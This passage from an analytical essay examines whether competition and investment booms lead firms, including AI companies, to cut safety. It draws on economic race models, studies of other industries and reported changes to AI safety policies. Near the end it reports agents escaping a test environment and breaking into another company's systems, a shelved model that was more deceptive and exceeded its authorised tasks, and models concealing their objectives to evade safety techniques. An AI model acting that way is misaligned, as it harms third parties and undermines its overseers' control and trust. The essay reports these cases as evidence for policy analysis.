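On this account, how reckless firms are depends on how steeply profit rises with progress, so a boom doesn't make them more reckless just by making AI more valuable. Rivalry can make profit rise much more steeply. Suppose a year of progress makes a firm's product 2% more profitable and also wins it enough customers from an equally advanced rival to raise its profit by another 8%. The disaster rate starts at 1% a year and rises by about 22% with each year of progress.

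If progress won no customers from the rival, both firms would stop after 3.5 years, when the disaster rate reached 2% and the total chance of disaster was about 5%. With rivalry, the leader could continue for as long as 11.5 years, until the rate reached 10% and the total chance was 36%. It might stop sooner if the other firm had already dropped out. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a lower limit, which in this example is about 8.4 years and a 19% chance of disaster.

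A bigger market can shorten the race. In one of the paper's examples, progress lowers the cost of making a product. If the most any customer would pay is five times the original cost, the firms cut that cost by at most 44% before stopping. At seven times, they cut it by at most 22%, and at nine times or more they stop immediately. They stop because their profit margins are already so large that lower costs would add proportionally little profit.

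These firms have no debts, though, and fixed payments would make owners' profits rise by a larger percentage than earnings. Suppose the firm that earns $10 billion owes lenders $8 billion of it every year. A 10% rise in earnings then lifts what the owners keep from $2 billion to $3 billion. They would accept up to about a 33% chance of disaster for that gain, compared with about 9% if the firm had no debt. Long contracts for computing power could have a similar effect. How companies pay for the AI build-out may therefore affect safety more than its size does.

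### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

In the example above, two rational firms that can see each other do not race forever, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and stop too. But if the rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses customers while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that with a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes can be each firm's best response to the other.

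In the paper's numerical example, the delay is long enough only if it averages more than 15 times as long as a racing industry could expect to survive. This limit is forgiving, but it gets stricter as firms care less about the future or as progress becomes more profitable. Even when detection is fast, firms may go too far because each wants the other to stop first, though the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

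Armstrong and colleagues' warning therefore applies only to some kinds of information. Knowing how close a rival is may lead a firm to cut safety, but being able to see that a rival has stopped makes it safer for the firm to stop too.

Even this information can backfire when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that some firms are irrational and will never stop. In the same example, let each firm put the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, and measure delays against the time that a racing industry could expect to survive:

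- **More than 2.3 times as long:** rational firms can both stop at an agreed time, although they might also race for ever.
- **Between 0.56 and 2.3 times:** they always race for ever. A firm would rather keep going until it sees its rival stop, and because both do this, neither stops.
- **Less than 0.56 times:** a firm can afford to stop first, since a rational rival will quickly follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a large improvement would support. The low 8% figure is not reassuring, because the example assumes a disaster rate so high that even a small chance of cooperation is worth a gamble.

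### If someone else will cause the disaster anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. Two players decide whether to release AGI first, and each suffers the full cost of a disaster whoever releases it. Suppose release costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player $10 trillion. For a prize of *V* billion dollars, the expected payoffs are:

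- releasing first: 0.9*V* − 1,000 − 100
- letting the rival release: −1,000

The expected disaster loss of $1 trillion is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice. Releasing first is better for a player whenever the prize is above $111 billion. But the player who releases loses money on average unless the prize is above $1.22 trillion, and the two players together lose money on average unless it is above $2.33 trillion. Doubling the cost of the disaster raises both break-even points but leaves the $111 billion threshold unchanged.

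The cancellation depends on the rival releasing the same system at the same moment if the player holds back. If there is a 50% chance that nobody would release it, holding back avoids $500 billion of expected losses, and the prize must exceed $667 billion for releasing to be worthwhile. The paper contrasts its result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a severe enough disaster can make cooperation stable. Players in the RAND model choose whether to start racing, while the paper assumes the race is already under way.

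A race also becomes more dangerous when companies believe they are more cautious than their rivals. If a company thinks its system is 90% safe and its rival's is 89%, releasing first reduces its expected disaster loss by $100 billion. That covers the cost of release, so the company would release even without a prize for winning. If it feared a worse disaster, it would be even more eager to release first. For the same reason, a smaller accident that alerted everyone to the danger might speed up the race.

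Sharing the prize would help. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the runner-up about 48% of it would raise the release threshold to $2.33 trillion, the best level for the two players together. Another option is to make whoever releases an unsafe system liable for twice the loss that each player suffers, though according to the paper, no company could put up that much money against a global disaster.

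### What owners can lose

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm their company does. Suppose a step in development is worth $120 billion to the owners of a company valued at $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed. The step adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $500 trillion of harm, roughly four years of world output.

| | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss from a 0.1% chance |
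|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 trillion | $500 billion |
| Owners | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion |

For the owners, the step is worth 80 times what it costs. They would still gain if the chance of disaster were 5%, although society's expected loss would then be $25 trillion. (Owners also live in the world that the disaster damages, but each bears only a small part of that harm.)

The step may still be good for society, because customers benefit too. If the owners keep 2.2% of the total benefit, the average share in Nordhaus's work, a step worth $120 billion to them is worth about $5.5 trillion to society as a whole. That exceeds an expected loss of $500 billion, but not one of $25 trillion. If the owners keep more than 24%, the total benefit is less than $500 billion, and society loses even at the lower risk.

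Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a single firm's incentives match society's only when it bears the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. A company that keeps 2.2% of the benefit would need to bear 2.2% of the harm, or $11 trillion for a $500 trillion disaster. That is more than seven times what the company in the example is worth.

Competition can lead firms to release AI systems too early or too late. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can each release a system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets a larger market share, which can push both firms to release too early. But releasing a system also reveals whether it is safe. If the two systems are similar, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk of going first, and then too few firms release early.

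Two firms are more likely to release a system too early when being first brings a bigger advantage and when they use similar technology. Sometimes both would be better off if both waited, but each releases early because it expects the other to. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so it fits serious accidents better than the end of humanity. For everyday failures, competition may even improve safety, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues.

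### Where the models disagree

| Model | More firms | More money | A larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more dangerous | Not included | More dangerous if it widens the gap between winning and losing |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | Sooner and more dangerous | Sooner; safer below a critical number of firms, more dangerous above it | More dangerous in the simplified example |
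| Polborn | Safer beyond two, if players fear disaster enough | Not included; cheaper development could weaken restraint | More dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | More dangerous if it makes profit steeper | No effect unless it changes how steeply profit rises | No effect if all profits rise in proportion |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Disaster losses still cancel | Earlier release if it lowers the cost of release | Earlier release |
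| Choi and colleagues | A second firm can make release too early or too late | Not included | Earlier release if the reward for being first grows |

Part of the disagreement about how the number of competitors affects safety comes from different assumptions about whose technology can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can, so a team with many rivals is unlikely to win and will probably never face the consequences of its own carelessness. Polborn assumes that the risk depends on the most dangerous technology, whoever owns it. That seems closer to AI today, where several companies release powerful models and any of them could cause harm.

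The other cause is how much the decision-maker stands to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster destroys only profits. Doubling the prize doubles both a firm's possible gain and its possible loss, so the firm takes the same risks. But when more firms share the market, each has less to lose and more customers to take from others. If five equally advanced firms competed in the example with the 10% profit gain, a year of progress would raise each one's profit by 14.8%, and they would tolerate a higher disaster rate.

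Polborn's players also lose their lives, and that loss is the same regardless of the prize's size or the number of rivals. This reverses both predictions, so a larger prize makes the players more reckless and more rivals make them less reckless.

The prediction for AI may therefore depend on who controls the companies. Shareholders who care only about their shares have the same incentives as Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so new competitors should worry us more than high valuations. Founders who fear for their own lives are closer to Polborn's players, and a bigger prize would tempt them to take risks more than new competitors would.

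## Has financial pressure cut safety in other industries?

Financial pressure has made several other industries less safe, usually by a modest amount. Airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, and workers got hurt more often at firms with heavy debts. But safety can also worsen in a boom. Injury rates at American metal mines rose with metal prices, even though the mines had more money to spend on safety.

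### Railways paid by the mile

In the 1860s two companies built the first railway across the western United States, the Union Pacific from the east and the Central Pacific from the west. Smithsonian Associates' *Building America Transcontinental Railroad* explains that the government gave both companies land and lent them money for each mile of track they completed. The loans were in government bonds worth $16,000 to $48,000 a mile, depending on the terrain.

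The law set no meeting point for the Central Pacific and Union Pacific railroads, so neither company had a reason to stop as their crews drew close, according to the National Park Service. The crews prepared roadbeds, known as grades, past each other for 250 miles. The University of Groningen's *The Central Pacific and Union Pacific Railroads* points out that the companies' engineers could have worked out roughly where the tracks would meet, but the companies insisted on carrying on. The duplication ended only after Congress fixed the meeting point at Promontory Summit, Utah. The National Park Service's *Parallel Grading* dates that decision to 10 April 1869.

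The payments made this waste profitable, even on miles where a company would probably never lay track. According to History Moments (2018), the Central Pacific obtained two-thirds of its bonds for a graded stretch that its track had not reached. The rate between the two mountain ranges was $32,000 a mile, so the advance was about $21,000 a mile. A National Park Service handbook puts total spending on unused grade at about $1 million, or roughly $4,000 for each of the 250 miles.

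Union Pacific also earned as much for a poor mile of track as for a good one, as long as it passed inspection. Its crews laid track on frozen ground in the winter of 1868–69 and had to redo some of it after the thaw. They used soft cottonwood sleepers and temporary timber bridges that the company soon had to replace.

A 1919 history by John Moody, reprinted in Legends of America's *Linking the Oceans*, reports that growing financial difficulties further sped up construction, because the railway needed paying traffic. We can't tell whether the race also killed more workers, since the Central Pacific kept no reliable count of the Chinese labourers who died building its line.

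### Why British railways delayed safer signals and brakes

British railways were slow to adopt two inventions that prevented collisions. Block signalling divides a line into sections and allows only one train into each section at a time. Continuous brakes let the driver brake every carriage from the engine. Government inspectors recommended both for decades but could not impose them on lines that were already open.

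On 12 June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, whose continuous brakes worked only while they were connected to the engine. The carriages rolled back into the next train, and about 80 people died. By the end of August Parliament had passed a law that let the government require block signalling on passenger lines and continuous brakes that came on automatically if a train broke apart.

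Weak profits don't explain the delay well. The London and North Western was one of the richest railways in the country, yet it kept an inferior chain brake into the 1880s. Most companies also complied within a few years of the law, which suggests they could have afforded the equipment earlier.

Weak liability explains more about poor railway safety than financial pressure does. From 1846 the families of passengers killed through a railway's negligence could sue the company, and railways paid out large sums. Railway workers had far weaker rights, because until 1880 the courts generally rejected claims for accidents caused by a fellow worker. Safety roughly followed these rights. By 1889 most busy passenger lines had block signalling, but several hundred railway workers still died on the job each year.

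Liability can't be the whole explanation either, since railway companies faced the threat of passengers' claims and still did not fit good brakes to every train. They had chosen incompatible brake systems, so companies that exchanged carriages had a reason to wait for a common standard.

### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

Case histories like these can't separate the effect of financial pressure from that of other causes. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tried to do so with data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Accidents themselves reduce profit, so using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking that effect for a cause.

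An airline margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of how much airlines typically differ) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

This estimate is imprecise and on its own could be due to chance. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That counts against the explanation that some airlines have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

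The link was strongest for the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that regulators may watch them more closely. She could not tell from her data whether less profitable airlines lacked the cash for safety, had less to lose because they were closer to bankruptcy, or cared less about their reputations.

More competition did not obviously make flying more dangerous. In 1978 the American government began letting airlines choose their own routes and fares, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Safety rules stayed in force, however, so we can't infer from this what competition would do without them.

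### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked at a much wider range of industries. They combined injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injury rates at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

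Injuries followed past debt but had no relation to future debt, so the accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing. Still, a firm that borrows more may be changing in other ways. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash a firm had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- **A tax holiday in 2004:** firms with foreign profits could bring them home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
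- **The financial crisis:** some firms happened to have a lot of debt to refinance in 2008, when lenders had little to offer.
- **Changes in the oil price:** when it rose, oil companies had more cash for their workplaces in other industries.

In each case, injuries fell at firms that gained cash, or rose at firms that lost it, compared with similar workplaces. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The evidence from the tax holiday is the most convincing, because the oil test covered only 19 oil companies and the firms with debt to refinance already differed from the others before the crisis.

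Cutting safety didn't seem to benefit shareholders. A one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% fall in its value. But the benefits of safety work arrive slowly and are hard to measure, so a firm that needs cash now may cut it anyway.

Lenders can worsen the effect of financial pressure on safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety declines after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

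### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

Profitable companies can also be under pressure. In early 2005 eBay's share price fell by 22% after its quarterly profit missed analysts' forecasts by one cent a share. Managers who expect to narrowly miss a forecast can cut spending or push staff to produce more before the quarter ends.

Caskey and Ozel tested whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts harms workers in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017). They studied 868 American firms, according to their article reprinted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Firms that met or just beat forecasts had injury rates 5–15% higher than other firms, with a central estimate of about 12%. That is about one injured worker in 24, compared with one in 27 at other firms, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds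 efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

Firms that missed their forecasts also had fewer injuries than those that just met them. If a shortage of money fully explained the injuries, we would expect the opposite. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending, which includes training, and at those whose workers had produced more.

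Caskey and Ozel report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) that the link between earnings pressure and workplace injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record.

This is a correlation, and an unusually busy firm might both reach its forecast and have more accidents. Attention from analysts may even reduce injuries. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and suggests that analysts act as outside monitors. Pressure to meet a short-term forecast could still be harmful, even if close scrutiny by analysts is not.

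### Racing to publish first

The closest thing to a study of corner-cutting in a research race comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of these shapes. It scores every structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment captured, so they could compare the quality of scientists' work and not just the attention it received.

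Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract from what scientists knew about it before they started. Structures predicted to attract many citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists also finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many structures as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals and had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. If competition explains the difference between the two slopes, racing shortened important projects by more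 than four months, or about 20%, and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

A survey experiment supported this result. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a competitor was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a competitor was likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. But the score doesn't capture everything that suffers in a rush, such as the care that goes into growing a good crystal.

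Racing didn't necessarily get results to other scientists sooner, either. The publicly funded groups released their structures about a year earlier on average, largely because they didn't write a paper first.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work. Improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

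### Why a boom can help and harm safety

The airline study and the research on debt suggest that more money should make firms safer. The studies of forecasts and scientific races suggest that firms will still cut corners if they have enough to lose by being late. An investment boom relieves the shortage of money, but it can also give firms more to lose by being late.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested which effect was stronger in American metal mines, using three decades of prices for 16 metals and records of each mine's injuries and safety inspections. Most metals have a world price that no single American mine can influence, so a price rise works like a small boom that the mine didn't cause.

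When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% in the next quarter, and inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations. If the same relationship held for large changes, a doubling of the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%. Severe injuries rose too, so workers weren't just reporting more minor ones. Injuries also increased among experienced miners, so new recruits can't account for all of the rise.

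Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose parent company also mined a different metal. When the price of the other metal rose, the parent had more cash to share, but stopping work at the first mine cost no more than before. Injuries at the first mine fell, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that cash improves safety. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, the higher cost of stopping work outweighed the benefit of the extra cash.

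This suggests that a boom affects different kinds of safety work differently. Suppose a month of extra testing costs an AI company $50 million, and each month of delay costs it $100 million in lost profit. In a boom, the lost profit might rise to $1 billion a month. The company can easily afford the $50 million, but the total cost of the extra month has risen from $150 million to $1.05 billion. We expect such a company to hire more safety researchers, who can work alongside everyone else, but to become less willing to postpone a release.

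### Do these results apply to rare disasters?

Researchers can study workplace injuries because they are common. Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had about four a year for every 100 workers. Even plane crashes are almost too rare to study this way. Rose's data include roughly 120 fatal accidents, compared with nearly 1,000 accidents of all kinds, and her estimate for fatal accidents was much less precise. A study needs about 3,500 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in risk between two equal groups of firms, and nobody could collect that much evidence on disasters that might happen only once.

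Firms have the same difficulty. A manager who cuts training may see injuries rise within a year, but a firm can run a small risk of catastrophe for decades without any sign of it.

A good record on common accidents can also be misleading. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from larger accidents. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, so a shortage of cash did not force it to cut costs.

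Firms may also have less incentive to prevent disasters than ordinary injuries. Caskey and Ozel found less harm where injuries cost firms more, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a firm about $99,000. But owners can't lose more than their company is worth, so this deterrent is weaker for the largest disasters. On the other hand, firms and regulators may take more care with a hazard that could kill many people than with sprains and falls.

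The measured effects are much smaller than those in some models of racing. If financial pressure raised the chance of a disaster by 15%, the top of Caskey and Ozel's range, a 5% chance would become 5.75%. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivalry could raise that chance from 5% to as much as 36%.

However, most of these studies compare ordinary good and bad years, and even the scientific races had modest stakes. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. If biologists rush to avoid a loss that small, AI companies that expect one winner to take most of the market may be under much stronger pressure.

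## Have AI companies cut safety under competitive and investor pressure?

AI companies have weakened some of their safety promises, and competition is one of the main reasons they give. It is much less clear that they have cut safety work itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back powerful models in 2026 while they improved safeguards. There is little direct evidence that investors asked either company for less safety.

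### How would we know?

Safety spending can rise in dollars while it falls as a share of the budget. Suppose a company spends $100 million of a $1 billion budget on safety, and two years later $300 million of a $6 billion budget. The amount has tripled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. For a fixed set of tests, such as checking whether a model can help someone make a known chemical weapon, the amount matters more. The share is a better guide if each more powerful model brings dangers that nobody has studied.

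American accounting rules require a listed company to report its research spending but not how much of it went to safety, so going public did not oblige Anthropic to publish its safety spending. Companies can also define safety spending differently, because a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice is both a safety measure and part of the product. Without comparable figures for 2025 and 2026, we can't say whether safety's share of money, staff or computing power has gone up or down.

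The number of safety staff is also becoming a less useful measure of safety effort. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A safety team of the same size may therefore get more done than it did a year ago. But the prospectus also warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that research.

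In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligence. By May 2024, both leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account suggests that OpenAI favored products over safety research when it allocated scarce chips.

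OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power the company had in 2023. Even kept in full, the promise would amount to 2% of OpenAI's computing power if the total later grew tenfold.

### How long do testers get?

If a boom makes delay more expensive, as it did at the metal mines, testing time should suffer before safety budgets do.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests can't fully replace the weeks a person spends looking for dangers that nobody thought to write a test for.

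In October 2024, Anthropic changed how often it assessed its models for dangerous capabilities, from every three months of improvements to every six. It still had to run an assessment sooner if the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. This is a plausible technical reason, but a longer interval also means a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for longer.

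Fast progress can make even a careful test out of date. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

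Testing can fall behind model releases even if no one cuts the testing budget. If a trial takes nine months and a company replaces its best model every four months, the results apply to a model that is two generations old.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

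In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with promises that depend partly on what its competitors do. It now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of other companies, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. It says of the stricter ones that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix covers models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It sets out when Anthropic would delay them:

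| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
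| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row, which is an inference from what the appendix leaves out, describes the situation most like a race. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still included the appendix. The appendix may soon matter, because Anthropic told investors in November that its next models might reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

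Anthropic says it made the change because evidence of danger had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, and because American politics had turned against regulation. It also says the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

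Anthropic was blunter with journalists about why it eased its AI safety restrictions. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

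Competition and technical difficulty probably both mattered. If a security standard were impossible to meet, a developer with no competitors could wait until somebody solved the problem. Anthropic argues that if it waited, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

This is the reasoning of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use it to justify going faster.

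Anthropic changed a promise about its future conduct. It says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless competitors continue, "has not yet arisen". It had already introduced safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders still think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now expect it to make an effort on safety only where this would not interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies what happened, but doesn't consider it wrong.

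An earlier change looks more like convenience. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. But the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month the company first had to apply it.

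Anthropic did not mention investors in any of its explanations for the February change. The timing is weak evidence of investor pressure. The company closed a large funding round that month, and a promise to stop development might have worried investors in the round, but investors had been funding Anthropic under the old promise for more than two years.

### OpenAI's clause about careless competitors

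Ten months earlier, OpenAI had said it might change its safeguards in response to competitors. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes changes to its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the company says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

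Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause and to OpenAI making it voluntary to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose one company carelessly releases a model that helps people plan cyberattacks. A second or third company that releases a similar model adds little to the danger, because attackers already have that help. Each could relax its safeguards and truthfully say that it had barely changed the overall risk. But if the first company then withdrew its model, attackers could still use the others.

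OpenAI explicitly says in its policy that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless, although it would have to tell the public if it did. Anthropic promises to delay only if its competitors are careful or far behind. Under both policies, the least careful leading developer can lower the standards of the others. Semafor reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

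### Models that companies held back

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for concern: early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, reporting that with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra, which OpenAI released that month, was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating that requires stronger safeguards.

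OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

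OpenAI also proposed stricter rules for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. By November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

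OpenAI's changed view of the risk explains these decisions better than competition does, because the pause followed a serious accident. OpenAI also delayed a model while the company was losing a lot of money, which should have added to the pressure to release it.

Some of these delays also made commercial sense. Few customers want an agent that deceives them or does things they have not authorised, and a company whose agents break into another firm's systems may have to pay for the damage. OpenAI's restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle a danger that customers don't notice.

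Anthropic held back a model even earlier, in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model too good at hacking for a general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) calls this an unusual stance for a company reportedly preparing to go public, but one that could benefit it in the long run. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

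### What did holding back cost?

The public waited about two months for a model like Mythos. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in that quarter, though it might have grown faster without the restriction.

Investors did not seem to mind the restriction either. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by early June (Dawn, 2026). Investors may even have seen the restriction as a sign of how powerful Anthropic's models were.

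It is harder to judge how much OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation hurt the company. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1, and customers could use the original Astra in the meantime. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says the pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI has no public share price to show how investors reacted. It has reportedly lowered its target valuation, but that could have many other causes.

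Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of investors' views on safety. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports first trades at roughly $111. The shares then lost about a quarter of their value and regained it, all within two weeks. No known change in Anthropic's safety policy was large enough to explain those swings.

A company that holds back a release loses sales, but this doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the company can still use the model internally to write code and do research. Anthropic's business plan depends on AI speeding up its research. Pausing training hurts a company more because it also delays the next model.

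OpenAI's pause in training is therefore better evidence of restraint than the restriction on Mythos. So is a delay at Anthropic. According to a company spokesperson in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, to improve security for a recent model.

### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

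Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan counted about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages as covering risks to the business.

Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they are aligned. It also warns that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Because shareholders' losses are also limited, most of the harm would fall on other people.

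Mowshowitz thinks the same filing plays down the danger. In that reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz also finds that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

Nolan and Mowshowitz are looking at different things. A company can be sued for hiding a known risk from investors, so it has good reason to include plenty of warnings, but less reason to advertise that it might give up profits to avoid those risks. If Mowshowitz is right about the tone, Anthropic may have expected investors to dislike costly safety measures, but the wording of a prospectus doesn't show that the company changed its behaviour to please them.

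On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised not to let business or political pressure set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). He had sounded less confident in December 2025, when he said competition created a lot of pressure.

### Can investors overrule the people in charge of safety?

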